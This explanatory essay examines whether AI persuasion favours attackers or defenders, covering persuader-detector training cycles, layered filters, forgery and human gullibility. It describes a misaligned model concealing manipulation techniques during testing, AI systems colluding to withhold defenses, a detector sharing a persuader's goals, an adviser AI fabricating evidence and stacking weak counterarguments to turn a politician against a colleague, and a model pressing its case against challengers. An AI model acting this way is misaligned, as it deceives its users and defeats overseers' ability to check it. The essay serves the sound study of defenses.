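The proposal begins with a persuader, a capable model that developers train to convince people of statements the developers already know to be true or false. The model may use any trick that works, so the developers keep it in a secure environment. An easy version would use statements about science or history and test them on paid online workers. A harder but more useful version would use the kinds of claims that AI systems make in their normal work, such as an explanation of why a program has a certain structure, and test them on the people who supervise those systems. Ideally, these supervisors wouldn't know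 that deception was more likely than usual.

A second AI, the analyzer, studies the results and describes the techniques. Each description must be clear enough for a person to check whether a text uses the technique, given enough time and some help from simpler AI systems. An appeal to emotion would qualify, as would a subtler technique such as using the word "important" in two slightly different senses in the same argument. Davidson also suggests searching existing text. Researchers could list 500 true and 500 false claims, collect ten arguments for each, and look for features of the 10,000 arguments that are more common when the claim is false.

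Narrow detectors then learn to recognize the techniques. A detector could monitor a chatbot's conversations, warn someone judging a debate between two AI systems, or help train models not to manipulate. Because people can understand each technique, they can check random samples of the detector's work. Developers could also teach people about the most dangerous techniques and test whether this makes them less vulnerable.

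The persuader then tries again with people who have the detector's help, so it has to look for techniques the detector doesn't catch. Developers repeat this cycle until the persuader stops finding new techniques, and run it again for each new generation of models.

A detector's warning can be useful without being conclusive. Davidson imagines a warning that an argument's features, taken together, are three times as likely to accompany a false claim as a true one. How much a reader should doubt the claim depends on how common false claims are. If half of all claims are false, the warning raises the probability that this one is false from 50 to 75 percent. If a tenth are false, it raises the probability from 10 to 25 percent, so a filter that blocked every claim with this warning would mostly block true ones.

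### Why defenders might stay a few steps ahead

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models, attackers and defenders search at the same time, but Davidson's proposal lets the defender search first. Developers train one version of a model to find as many manipulation techniques as it can, and they train a detector on those techniques. They then release the detector with the ordinary version of the model, which has not practiced the techniques, and never release the manipulative version. If the ordinary model invents a technique during a conversation, the near-identical manipulative version probably found it earlier. The argument fails if the ordinary model invents a technique that the manipulative version missed.

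Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a similar argument about software in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He accepts that an attacker with sole access to a superintelligent bug finder would find many flaws in the short term. But if such tools are openly available, developers can run them on every program before releasing it. For persuasion, he wants individuals to have AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them. A person facing a superintelligent persuader would then have the help of an analyzer that is only slightly less capable. An early example is a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone and checks links and rumors.

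Beth Barnes's essay *Risks from AI persuasion*, which also relies heavily on Shulman's ideas, argues that filters can protect people from manipulation if they track the truth well enough and people adopt them before powerful persuasion arrives. After that there is probably a point of no return, because whoever controls the persuasive systems can take over any effort to certify which AI is truthful.

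The defender's head start also depends on how well developers test their models. A criminal group that trains its own persuader will not share the results, although detectors may still recognize its techniques if its model is no more capable than those the developers tested. Defenders may also not do the work in time. In the discussion of *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked people who expect defensive AI to stay ahead why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots can induce.

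### The equilibrium argument

Davidson's argument about where this process leads depends on a distinction between symmetric and asymmetric persuasion techniques. Symmetric techniques work about equally well for true and false claims. Asymmetric techniques, such as Davidson's example of deductive reasoning, work much better for true claims. Detectors can learn to recognize both kinds.

If a detector treats symmetric techniques as a warning sign, persuaders have a reason to avoid them. If it also treats asymmetric techniques as evidence of honesty, persuaders with true claims have a reason to use them whenever they can. Persuaders with false claims can only imitate those techniques, so the outcome then depends on whether they can imitate good arguments better than the detector can spot the imitations.

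To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a symmetric technique convinces 70 percent of people whether or not the claim is true, while an asymmetric one convinces 60 percent when the claim is true and 20 percent when it is false. Without detectors, everyone uses the symmetric technique. If warnings cut its success rate to 40 percent, honest persuaders switch to the asymmetric technique, but liars don't, because it would convince only 20 percent of people for them. Only liars then use the symmetric technique, so a warning practically proves that the claim is false. As people learn this, the symmetric technique stops working, and liars have to use the asymmetric one, imitating honest persuaders but convincing only 20 percent of people.

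This is probably the best argument for the position, because it reduces the need for a complete list of manipulative techniques. A listener who can recognize good arguments can be suspicious of everything else, including tricks nobody has cataloged, just as a computer that runs only approved programs doesn't need a list of every virus.

Some lies still work at equilibrium (20 percent in the example), and whether that share keeps falling depends on whether detection improves faster than imitation. The argument also depends on the persuader caring only about the current conversation. A persuader that planned further ahead might avoid asymmetric techniques even when its claims were true, so that the detector never learned to expect them and later lies were more likely to succeed. Davidson thinks training that rewards each conversation separately would prevent this, but explicitly excludes models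 that give up reward for some purpose of their own.

If honest persuaders do move to asymmetric techniques, AI advisers would tend to lead people to true conclusions, a benefit beyond stopping lies. Shulman discussed the political side of this with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, including how trustworthy AI advisers could change the way governments work.

### Automating the weaker side

The security expert Bruce Schneier made an older argument for optimism in *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance* (2018). Attackers have long had the advantage on the internet. Computers work quickly and at scale, so one attack can infect millions of machines. People are better at telling a real attack from a false alarm, working out what is happening and deciding how to respond, but they are slow and get bored. Defense is worse off because it depends on people. As AI takes over tasks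 that only people could do, both sides will improve, but Schneier believes defense has more to gain.

Schneier was writing about internet security, but much of his argument applies to manipulation. A company can send a million fraudulent-looking offers in an afternoon, while each recipient has to judge the offer alone, with whatever attention they can spare. Software that did some of this judging would help recipients where they are weakest.

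However, the argument works only if attackers depend less on people than defenders do. That is true of mass email, but not of the kinds of persuasion that probably work best. Barnes argues that the supply of personalized human attention severely limits existing persuasion, and that friends and partners likely influence people's views much more than brief messages do. AI could remove that limit on attention for attackers too. And while a company can automate the reading of security alerts, the target of persuasion still has to decide what to believe. Schneier himself wrote that many details of the prediction were probably wrong and that AI would likely introduce asymmetries nobody could foresee.

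### When both sides use similar models

Attackers and defenders who use similar models would probably discover many of the same manipulation techniques, and this overlap would help the defender just as it does with software flaws. Davidson's proposal deliberately increases the overlap, because the model that searches for techniques is nearly the same as the one people will later need protection from.

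Another reason to expect similar models to be evenly matched is that the attacker and defender can make the same predictions. An attacker might have a model write a hundred versions of a message and send the one it predicts will be most persuasive. A defender with an equally good model can predict which way that message is likely to push the reader. It is harder to tell whether the push is illegitimate, because sound arguments also change minds and the defender never sees the 99 discarded versions. A consistent pattern across many messages would be better evidence than any single message.

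Attackers can reduce the overlap by using private information about their targets or training their models for a particular kind of fraud. Similarity also hurts the defender, because a detector that comes from the same process as a persuader may share its blind spots or, in the worst case, its goals. In the discussion of Buterin's essay, Abram Demski, another AI researcher, pointed out that companies train their models with similar methods and data, and worried that even hundreds of AI companies might not provide independent checks on one another.

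### What the position needs and what it assumes

Garfinkel and Dafoe's four conditions are together enough to make the attacker's success rise and then fall, and the case for saturation depends mainly on the fall. Gap exploitation explains only the rise, and it is easy to accept because manipulators already succeed against people with little protection. Aggregative success is also easy to accept if success means the number of people manipulated, although small chances of manipulating each person still add up across a large population.

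The position depends much more on the other two conditions. Defensive saturation would require people to have detectors that cover nearly every technique that works. Davidson provides a method for working toward this, but repeating the cycle until the persuader finds nothing new assumes that the supply of techniques runs out. Local defense superiority would require that a technique almost never works once a detector has flagged it. The proposal gives reasons to think AI can recognize manipulation, but someone who sees a warning may still believe the message. Only experiments on training and warnings can show how often that happens.

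The method might let people supervise AI systems trained with 100 times more effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) than they could otherwise handle, but Davidson doubts it would work for an AI with an IQ of 400. So it's better to read the proposal as a way to extend the range of capabilities over which defense holds than as a prediction that defense eventually wins. It supports lasting saturation only if new generations of AI eventually stop adding techniques that defenders cannot find or understand.

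### Giving the techniques to human manipulators

Davidson calls the research "gain of function," the term for experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and acknowledges it could do harm if powerful techniques leaked before defenses were ready. Secure testing and a rule against releasing the manipulative models reduce the risk from AI systems, but they do less to stop people from using the techniques. The researchers would have a tested list of ways to manipulate someone, which fraudsters, advertisers and political campaigns would all find useful.

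Defenders also struggle to protect the public without revealing manipulation techniques. Training people to resist a trick usually means describing it, and a detector that anyone can run lets a manipulator keep rewriting a message until the warning disappears. Similarly, a published software patch can show attackers the flaw before every user has installed it. But people cannot learn a new habit automatically, the way computers can install a patch.

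How much damage a leak would do depends on how powerful the undiscovered techniques are. Barnes offers an evolutionary reason to think that few are both easy and powerful. Human ancestors benefited from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation, so a stranger should not be able to manipulate people easily in a short conversation. If that's right, a leak would do limited damage. But Barnes's argument would also weaken one of Davidson's reasons for doing the research, that people might be very vulnerable to a few specific techniques and finding these could be a "big cheap win."

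### Whether the list can ever be complete

Some manipulation techniques may work only in a particular context. An AI that writes code in an unfamiliar language might mislead its supervisor in a way that never comes up in a test about history. Davidson proposes testing regularly in many settings that resemble real use, but this takes time because the experiments need human participants. A company that wants to use a three-month lead over its competitors for safety work may not have enough time. Slow manipulation is even harder to study, because learning how an AI companion can change someone's opinions over a year may take a year, and faster computers won't shorten that.

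Other methods of manipulation leave nothing suspicious in any one text. A chatbot could turn people against a group by rarely mentioning anything good about it. Davidson credits this example to Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, the scenario Buterin was answering. He replies that developers can measure how favorably a model describes different groups, on average, over many conversations. For techniques that people cannot understand at all, developers could train detectors directly on examples of honest and deceptive behavior. But people could not check these detectors' reasoning, so this approach gives up one of the main safeguards in the original design.

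In a separate comment, Davidson describes how a misaligned model (one whose goals differ from its developers') might conceal a weakness during testing so that nobody patches it, then exploit it later. So when the persuader stops producing new techniques, it may have run out or it may be withholding some. Davidson's proposal includes having people and other AI systems suggest techniques independently and training the model on any it missed. This would reveal a withheld technique only if those people or systems could find it too.

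*Wei Dai's Shortform* raises a deeper problem. Dai, a computer scientist who writes about philosophical problems in AI, thinks that defending against AI manipulation may require solving metaphilosophy, or understanding what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it good. That could take decades. The persuader's training depends on claims that researchers already know to be true or false. They know many such claims in chemistry, but hardly any about what a good life is or which political ideals deserve support. An AI could learn to win people over on these questions without anyone being able to tell whether it had misled them. None of Davidson's replies so far addresses this problem, which affects some of the beliefs that manipulators care about most.

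### Judging between two skilled AIs

Many plans for supervising advanced AI rely on debate, in which one system accuses another of manipulation and a person decides who is right. Davidson worries that both debaters might manipulate the judge, or that the subject might be too complicated for the judge to follow. Detectors are a partial answer because they can flag known manipulation techniques used by either debater. As Davidson concedes, they don't help if the judge cannot understand the subject at all.

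Some checks let the judge rely on what an AI does instead of having to decide which debater argued better. Suppose a coding AI gives speed as its reason for an unusual design, but a critic suspects that the real purpose was to create a security hole. Developers can give an identical copy the same task in a slightly altered program, where the design would be just as fast but would no longer create the hole. If the copy chooses a different design, the stated reason was probably false.

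Developers can also investigate a random sample of cases much more thoroughly than usual. If an AI manipulates people in 1 percent of cases, a sample of 100 has about a 63 percent chance of including at least one manipulative case. Sampling works poorly when manipulation is rare. If 1,000 cases in a million are manipulative, the chance falls below 10 percent. Davidson notes that an AI might save its lies for the few situations where they matter most.

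All of this assumes that the defender can trust its own AI. Kokotajlo objects that in the worst *AI 2027* scenario nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so the user has no loyal analyzer. Demski adds that if the best AI systems are misaligned and cooperate, they can decline to build a crucial defense or build a poor version of it. Davidson replies that this would be risky for the AIs, because developers could ask human experts to list the most promising defenses, notice if the AI had left out a good one, and train it to stop holding back. Kokotajlo doubts that an omission would ever look suspicious enough, because people would disagree about which defenses were obvious.

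Davidson's design tries to limit collusion by keeping most detectors narrow, with little ability to plan or to coordinate with the systems they monitor. But the subtlest techniques may require very capable detectors, which Davidson acknowledges are the most likely to collude. Narrow detectors may therefore be enough for ordinary scams, while protection against the most capable persuaders would depend on progress in making AI trustworthy.

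## The case that offense wins at scale

The hope that defense will saturate depends on treating manipulation techniques as flaws that defenders can find and fix. Those who expect growing investment to favor attackers raise several independent objections. Some of the weaknesses that manipulators exploit are habits that people can't do without, and some forgeries leave nothing to detect. Filters that miss a small share of manipulative messages miss more of them as the volume grows. And an AI that people adopt for protection could itself manipulate them.

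### Weaknesses that people rely on

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether publishing AI research does more to help people misuse it or to help others prevent misuse. AI researchers had been arguing about this since 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. Some critics cited the computer security principle that publishing a flaw helps people fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that this principle applied to AI, because misuse of AI often exploits how people deal with one another rather than a mistake in a program.

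One of their examples is a fraud in which criminals used artificial speech to imitate a company's chief executive on the phone. It worked because people treat a familiar voice as strong evidence of who is speaking. This habit is useful in almost every call, whereas a typical software flaw is useful only to attackers.

Giving up a useful habit is a loss even when no one is attacking. Suppose a company's finance staff take 1,000 calls a year from executives, and one is fake. If they spend five minutes calling back on a known number each time, they use about 83 hours a year to stop one fraud. That is worthwhile if the fraud would have cost millions, but few families would do the same for each other's calls. The time spent depends mostly on the number of genuine calls, so it doesn't shrink if attacks become rarer.

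Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether an effective solution exists. One is more likely to exist if the weakness is superficial, if defenders can detect the attack and doing so is enough to stop or deter it, and if the attack isn't powerful enough to overwhelm any defense. They then ask how hard the solution is to spread. A website's owner can fix a weakness for all users by changing the code, but other solutions require many individuals to act. People also adopt some solutions more readily than others. Updating a program is easy, while replacing a lock or changing a social arrangement can take a lot of money or effort.

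Software does well by these standards. Developers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs update themselves. Physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up the convenience of a master key and replace locks by hand all over the world. In biology, there may be no remedy to distribute. Research that helps someone make a virus has less defensive value if scientists have struggled to develop a vaccine for that virus, as they have with HIV.

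Trust in a familiar voice is more like the master key than the software flaw, because it is useful and a complete fix would require billions of people to change. Still, defenders can often fix the most dangerous part of a habit and leave the rest. A bank can require a second check before large transfers without asking customers to distrust voices in general. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that a technical, institutional or behavioral solution will work in many cases. They claim only that social weaknesses will be harder to patch on average, and they call their analysis preliminary.

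Expensive defense doesn't by itself mean that growth in investment favors attackers. But AI can produce a thousand fake voices for almost the same price as one, while much of the burden of defense is people's time and inconvenience. Cheaper AI could therefore multiply the attacker's effective investment a hundredfold and barely change the defender's. That would change the ratio of the two investments rather than their scale, but it may be the change AI actually brings.

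Automated detection could spare people from changing their habits, but Shevlane and Dafoe see two difficulties. First, attackers can train their systems to evade a detector. A University of Washington team saw a version of this problem with Grover, a model it built to write fake news so that others could learn to detect it. After a detector filtered Grover's articles, the remaining ones were harder to catch, unless the team trained the detector on many of them. Second, a good detector may be impractical to use. Catching the fake executive might require software that listens to everyone's calls. If one call in 10,000 is fake and the software wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine calls, it raises about a hundred false alarms for each fake it catches.

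### Forgeries that leave nothing to find

Better detectors may not help if the attacker has them too. An economist has sketched four simple contests in which both sides have the same AI tools, and asked who gains as the tools improve. The answers are informal guesses, but they help explain why AI might favor defenders in software and attackers in fraud.

| Contest | Example | Who gains from better AI |
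|---|---|---|
| Finding holes that the defender can plug | Flaws in software | Defender |
| Finding holes that the defender can only watch | Gaps in a long border | Attacker |
| Forging something the defender can verify | Posts that break a website's rules | Defender |
| Forging something the defender can only examine | Spear phishing | Attacker |

Better searching helps defenders who can plug holes, because the holes eventually run out, but it gives defenders who can only watch holes more to watch. Suppose a defender has enough guards for ten holes. If both sides know of 20 holes, half are unguarded, but if both know of 200, 95 percent are. This assumes the number of guards stays the same, so the result would be weaker if AI could also do the guarding.

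Forgery is possible when the property that matters is not in the item itself. A website that bans insults can tell from a post's text whether it contains one, so any post that gets past a perfect filter is free of insults and the attacker has failed. But whether a message really came from someone's manager is a fact outside the message, so reading it can't settle the question. An attacker can use the same classifier to keep revising the message, so improving the classifier also improves the forgery. With a perfect classifier, the attacker could make the message look exactly like one the manager would write.

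This is why the sketch classifies spear phishing (fraudulent messages written for a particular person) as favoring offense, even though AI phishing detectors exist. The conclusion holds only if the recipient has to judge the message by itself. If the recipient can call the manager, or if the company's email system attaches a signature that outsiders cannot copy, better writing will not help the forger pass that check.

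Persuasion can resemble either kind of forgery. If a message gives the wrong closing time for a polling station, the audience's software can look up the right one on an official website, so better AI should help the audience. But when a stranger describes a private conversation or a politician states what they intend to do, the audience can only examine the claim itself, and a liar with good enough tools can make a false claim look just like an honest one. Many messages combine accurate facts that anyone can check with a false account of the motives behind them.

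Verification also has to be quick. If someone meets 200 factual claims in a day and each takes ten minutes to check, checking them all would take about 33 hours. The person has to choose which to check, so even verifiable claims start to resemble vulnerabilities that a defender can monitor but not fix. AI could do much of this checking, as long as the person can trust it.

The distinction also limits Davidson's hope that honest persuaders can move to techniques that liars cannot use as effectively. A good tool can confirm from the text alone that a deduction is valid, but usually not that its premises are true. A capable liar can write a valid deduction from false premises, so the listener still has to check the premises.

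### Stopping messages one at a time

Even when manipulation is detectable, a filter has to catch it in every message. If filters miss a fixed share of manipulative messages, the number of successful manipulations grows with volume, just as Garfinkel and Dafoe expect hits on a ship to grow when interceptors sometimes fail.

Filters are easier to scale than missiles because running the same software on ten times as many messages is fairly cheap. But as fraudulent messages multiply, defenders must also make the software more accurate to keep more from getting through. If filters miss 0.1 percent of a billion fraudulent messages, a million get through. To hold that number steady against ten billion, the filters can miss only 0.01 percent.

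Until now, volume has helped attackers less than it could have, because most mass campaigns send copies of the same attack. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, observes that when many copies of the same cyberattack hit one target, they typically all succeed or all fail. For example, a filter that recognizes one copy of a fraudulent email will probably recognize the rest. AI could remove this limit by making each attempt different.

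Lohn's paper also contains the best reply to the interception argument. Suppose an attack has to get past n separate defenses, each of which fails with probability p. If attackers make N independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

When the attacker's chance of success is small, it is roughly N × p^n, where N is the number of attempts, n is the number of layers of defense, and p is the chance that each layer fails. Each new layer multiplies the attacker's chance by p, so a few more layers can offset an enormous increase in attempts. In one of Lohn's examples, each defense fails 43 percent of the time, so adding one more than offsets a doubling of the attacks. Ten such defenses keep the chance of a breach from five attacks at about one in a thousand, and 27 would do at least as well against five million attacks.

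If this held for manipulation, growth would favor the defender. A fraudulent call might have to get past the telephone network's checks, a scam detector, the target's own doubts and a bank's delay on unusual transfers. But the formula holds only if the layers fail independently, and filters that read the same text may miss the same well-written messages. If 1 percent of messages look genuine to any filter that reads only the text, adding more such filters cannot reduce the share that gets through below 1 percent. The interception argument is therefore stronger when all the defenses examine the same message than when some of them check the sender or delay the payment.

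Lohn notes that organizations may struggle to add many layers of defense if each one slows people down or annoys them. For communication, the main drawback of these layers is likely to be that they block genuine messages. If each layer wrongly blocks 2 percent of them, ten layers block 18 percent and 27 layers block 42 percent, a failure rate few people would accept from a telephone.

Lohn also considers attackers who learn from failure. Suppose a defense stays broken once an attacker has beaten it, and each attempt has probability p of beating the current defense. The attacker then fails an average of only n(1 − p)/p times before getting through all n defenses. Doubling the number of defenses doubles the average number of failures instead of multiplying it many times over. Defenders can still win by catching the attacker during those attempts. With 15 defenses that each take about 20 attempts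 to break, and a 5 percent chance of detection on each attempt, the chance that any of 100,000 attackers gets through is under 5 percent.

That result assumes that detection ends the attack and lets the defender repair all the damage. This assumption fits a company's network better than a conversation. A persuader gets feedback from every reply and can immediately try another approach. A fraudster whose target hangs up can call someone else, and nobody repairs anything if the first target never reports the call.

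### When the adviser is the attacker

All of these defenses assume that the manipulator is an outsider. The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that the more dangerous AI persuader is an adviser that is right so often that trusting it is in the user's interest, rather than the pushy salesman people mistakenly picture.

The post imagines a politician whose AI tells them that a longtime human adviser is secretly working against them. The politician once ignored the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state later spent $40 million on emergency repairs. This time other sources seem to agree with the AI. A think tank's report criticizes the adviser's record, constituents' emails demand action on an issue the adviser said to ignore, and the chief of staff has noticed the adviser's absences. But the AI fabricated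 the report and wrote or amplified the emails. When the politician asks for the other side of the case, it gives the weakest counterarguments available.

Much of this manipulation needs no explicit lie. An assistant that summarizes documents can mislead by choosing which evidence to mention, and each summary would still pass a test for accuracy. The author also expects officials who check everything their AI tells them to lose out to rivals who don't. However, the author thinks the AI could get most people to do something slightly crazy, such as turning on a trusted colleague, but could not convince them that 1 + 1 = 3. The scenario also assumes that the systems outperform people at every remote job and have the goal of deceiving their users, and that nobody has taken precautions against them.

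AI advice already reaches official decisions with little checking. A reader of the post pointed to a British case from January 2026 in which police had banned Israeli fans from a soccer match, citing evidence that an AI had made up. This was an error rather than manipulation, but a deliberate falsehood could have influenced the decision in the same way.

Questioning a language model about its answer may not be enough to protect a user from manipulation, because the model may respond with more persuasion. MIT Sloan describes research in which consultants challenged a language model's results. The model apologized for errors but presented them as minor, and displayed its calculations prominently. As the consultants kept questioning it, it added appeals to its credibility, reinforced its arguments and tried to build rapport, without changing its conclusion.

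Investment in defense can therefore enlarge the attack surface. The adviser that screens a person's messages also controls what that person sees, and making it more useful gives people more reason to trust it. Advisers can still be worth using. Suppose someone falls for five manipulative messages a year, and an adviser would stop nine in ten of them. If a corrupted adviser would mislead its user 20 times a year, people who use advisers will still be misled less often on average unless more than 22.5 percent of advisers are corrupt. But if most people use the same model, they will be nearly all safe or nearly all exposed, because whoever corrupts that model reaches all its users at once.

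One commenter replied that societies already live with biased advisers. Human technical experts often exaggerate the threats from their own field or have political leanings, and politicians trust them too much or too little, yet this "has not been deadly to democracies." The commenter expected AI advisers to cause similar problems, unless decision-makers could no longer understand the issues even with help from advisers who disagreed with one another. The commenter also thought developers were unlikely to let their models answer the most important questions without constraints.

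The author answered that biased human advisers have done limited damage because each has reached few decision-makers, who still did most of the important thinking themselves. An AI could advise many officials at once and also choose and summarize what they read. The commenter agreed that the temptation to defer to such capable systems on every question of strategy would be large, but thought "persuasion" was the wrong name for the problem because the danger comes from the AI's competence, not from any special skill at persuading.

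It is still disputed how much people will defer to AI advisers and whether they will have independent advice. Democracies cope with biased experts partly because the experts have different biases and criticize each other in public. Several AI advisers with conflicting goals could criticize each other in the same way. The author recommends placing such systems where they can expose each other's lies, and recommends against giving one AI a memory shared across a whole government. But officials who watch two AIs accuse each other of lying might trust neither, or pick one and trust it completely.

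### The cost of distrusting everything

People who cannot tell which messages or advisers to trust could become suspicious of all of them. Fewer manipulations would then succeed, but people would also distrust honest messages and advisers. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that merely warning the public about fake content burdens people, especially if it makes them doubt true information too.

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper in *Philosophy & Technology*, argues that AI will become far more persuasive than people within our lifetimes, and that such systems may not be reliably truthful. If so, widespread AI-generated arguments would weaken the justification for any belief that people form through argument. Philosophers call this undercutting defeat. For example, learning that a thermometer is broken removes the reason for believing its reading without showing that the reading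 is wrong.

Manipulation could reduce how much a listener can trust even honest arguments. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that ordinary arguments convince a careful listener 90 percent of the time when the claim is true and 10 percent when it is false. A listener who finds the argument convincing can be 90 percent confident in the claim. Now suppose that half of all arguments come from a system that convinces the listener 90 percent of the time whether the claim is true or false. If the listener cannot tell which arguments those are, being convinced by any argument, including an honest one, justifies only 64 percent confidence.

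An attacker who only wants to stop people from acting on the truth could therefore succeed without convincing anyone of a lie. A contest success function that counts false beliefs would count this as a win for defense. Science would be especially vulnerable because it relies on experts changing their minds when they meet a good argument. The paper also warns that persuasive AI could intensify motivated reasoning, since people could ask for an excellent argument for whatever they want to believe.

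The loss would be smaller where people have some other way to check a conclusion. A mathematical proof that a computer has verified is no less reliable because a persuasive system wrote it, and people can still check a forecast against the next day's weather. General distrust would do the most harm on moral and political questions, where people have little besides argument to go on.

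## Doubts that the balance moves much, or that the concept fits persuasion

The arguments for saturation and for offense winning at scale both depend on the assumption that AI could shift the balance a lot. Some skeptics think large shifts are rare because attackers and defenders adapt to each other. Others object that "the balance" is too vague to measure, or that the concept makes no sense for persuasion. These objections don't support each other, because showing that a balance is stable requires a way to measure it.

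### Big changes in technology, small changes in outcomes

In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) looked at fields where technology has changed enormously. The cost of computing has fallen by a factor of about ten million since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor overwhelmed the internet. Sequencing a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. The share of the world's population killed in war varies greatly from year to year but shows almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013.

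Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that attackers are also defenders. An invader has to hold what it conquers, and hackers have to secure their own computers. A technology that makes attacking easier therefore makes everyone both more dangerous and more vulnerable, so their relative power may stay about the same. Tabarrok still expects AI to change the world a great deal, but doubts that the main changes will come from disruptions to the offense-defense balance.

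*A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* argues that the balance also stays stable because defenders spend more when they have more to lose. Suppose $10,000 worth of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier. The navy would buy any countermeasure that cost less than the carriers it expected to lose, so the price of the countermeasure limits the harm the drones can do. Accurate rifles made it easier to shoot a president from a distance, and the Secret Service responded with armored cars and bulletproof glass.

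This is a good argument about outcomes but a weak one about the balance. If a navy spends $1 billion to protect its ships from $10,000 worth of drones, no ship sinks, but defense has become far more expensive relative to attack. In terms of the contest success function, F has shifted toward the attacker and the defender has raised D to compensate. Likewise, the rate of successful fraud could be steady only because banks, platforms and families are spending much more to prevent it.

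Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. The balance is between two particular opponents, usually in a dispute over particular territory, while the global death rate combines every war. Deaths could even rise as the balance shifts toward defense, because the theory predicts longer wars when defense is strong, and long wars can kill more people, with the First World War as the usual example.

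O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead, because some theorists expect the number of states in a region to fall when offense has the advantage. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 percent of the world's land, and O'Keefe is confident that the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago controlled far less than 1 percent. This increase is weak evidence about the balance, because better transport and administration could also explain it.

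Military history also contains many shifts that don't show up in an average death rate. Ben Stewart, replying to Tabarrok, gave the example of castles, which favored defenders until cannons made them obsolete. A 2021 article from NDU Press, the US National Defense University's publisher, describes a "constantly shifting balance" driven by social, economic and political changes as well as technology.

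O'Keefe's most important point is that a temporary advantage can have permanent results. A conquered people gain nothing if their conqueror loses its advantage a century later. The same is true of some manipulation. A detector that arrives six months after a new kind of fraud may restore the old balance, but it won't recover stolen savings or reverse an election result.

Tabarrok's explanation for stability also fits some manipulators better than others. Rival political parties are both attackers and defenders, because they try to win over each other's supporters and have to keep their own. A telephone fraudster is only an attacker, because the pensioners they call won't try to talk them out of money. In a comment on Tabarrok's post, Wei Dai described a more extreme case, in which some people or AI systems have permanently fixed their own values and could manipulate everyone else's without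 having to defend their own.

### A modest shift that could still matter

Kokotajlo took a middle position in *Persuasion Tools*, a 2020 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk. He expected persuasion tools to improve slowly and defenses to improve too, so that societies would become worse at working out what is true, but not massively worse.

Even so, he thought small improvements could have large effects. He discussed an analyzer that tests which messages work and helps its user write better ones, and he thought a 10 percent increase in how well ideas spread would be a big deal. If each person who receives an idea passes it on to 10 percent more people, the tenth round of sharing reaches about 2.6 times as many. He also expected AI to learn much faster than earlier propagandists, who relied on delayed and unreliable signs of whether a message had worked. An AI system could try a tactic in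 millions of conversations and find the version that suits each kind of person.

He also worried that a society that reasons less well is worse at noticing and solving all its other problems, including the risks from AI. He gave a 5 percent chance that persuasion tools would turn out to be a more important problem than AI alignment.

When Kokotajlo wrote this, chatbots were still poor conversation partners, and progress has been faster than he expected. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that leading language models persuaded people in conversation more effectively than humans with a financial incentive to succeed. But the rest of his forecast was about how far defenses would offset such progress, and comparing two kinds of persuader doesn't test that.

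### Whether people are hard to fool

AI might also change little because people are already well defended against manipulation. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* that people have good mechanisms of "open vigilance," which check whether a message is plausible and whether its source deserves trust. These checks guard against harmful beliefs and make it safe to accept useful information.

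Mercier gives an evolutionary argument for this in *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, a 2024 interview. Communication lasts only if senders and receivers both benefit on average, so our ancestors would have evolved to stop listening if it had done them more harm than good. Mercier rejects the idea that manipulation and resistance developed together in an arms race, as in Barnes's evolutionary argument, because it assumes that people started out gullible. Chimpanzees generally ignore a person who points to show them where something is. If our ancestors were similarly distrustful, humans evolved to accept more information from others, and could do so because they could reject bad information.

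However, listening can be beneficial on average even when manipulation does a lot of harm. Suppose 95 of every 100 messages each give the listener 1 unit of benefit, and the other five are manipulative and each do 10 units of harm. Listening still has a net benefit of 45 units, even though manipulation cancels more than half the value of the honest messages.

Mercier also thinks many false beliefs do less harm than they seem to. He distinguishes intuitive beliefs, which guide what people do, from reflective beliefs, which people may profess without acting on them. Someone may say the Earth is flat mainly because they enjoy belonging to a group that says so. Some people in every society distrust vaccines, but the reasons they give vary, from autism to sterility to the old fear that smallpox inoculation would turn people into cows. Mercier concludes that the distrust usually comes first and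 people use the stories to justify it. If so, an AI that changes what people say they believe may have much less effect on what they do.

A reviewer at Traditions of Conflict, a site about anthropology and human history, agrees with Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* that people are not gullible but denies that this makes deception rare, because deceivers can exploit the signs that careful people rely on. Mercier himself once gave 20 euros to a man who posed as a doctor and claimed to have lost his wallet. Mercier explains that trusting the man made sense once he had accepted that he was a doctor, and that calling him a fraud would have been awkward. The reviewer thinks this shows why deception is common, since every society has conventions that people are reluctant to challenge and some people who will take advantage of that. Deceivers can also tell people what they are already inclined to believe.

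Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, concludes from research on lie detection that monitoring speakers for signs of trustworthiness is no more reliable than trusting them blindly. This need not refute Mercier's view, because he thinks people judge plausible news mainly by its source. But this protection depends on their ability to identify the source, and a cloned voice or a fabricated report can mislead them about it.

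Mercier writes that changing people's minds against their inclinations takes long-established trust, demonstrated expertise and sound arguments. A stranger's message rarely has all three, which is a good reason to doubt that AI-written messages will sway most people, even in large numbers. This is much less reassuring about an AI adviser that has been right for years, because it would have the trust and the expertise, and could offer arguments that seem sound.

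### Too many balances

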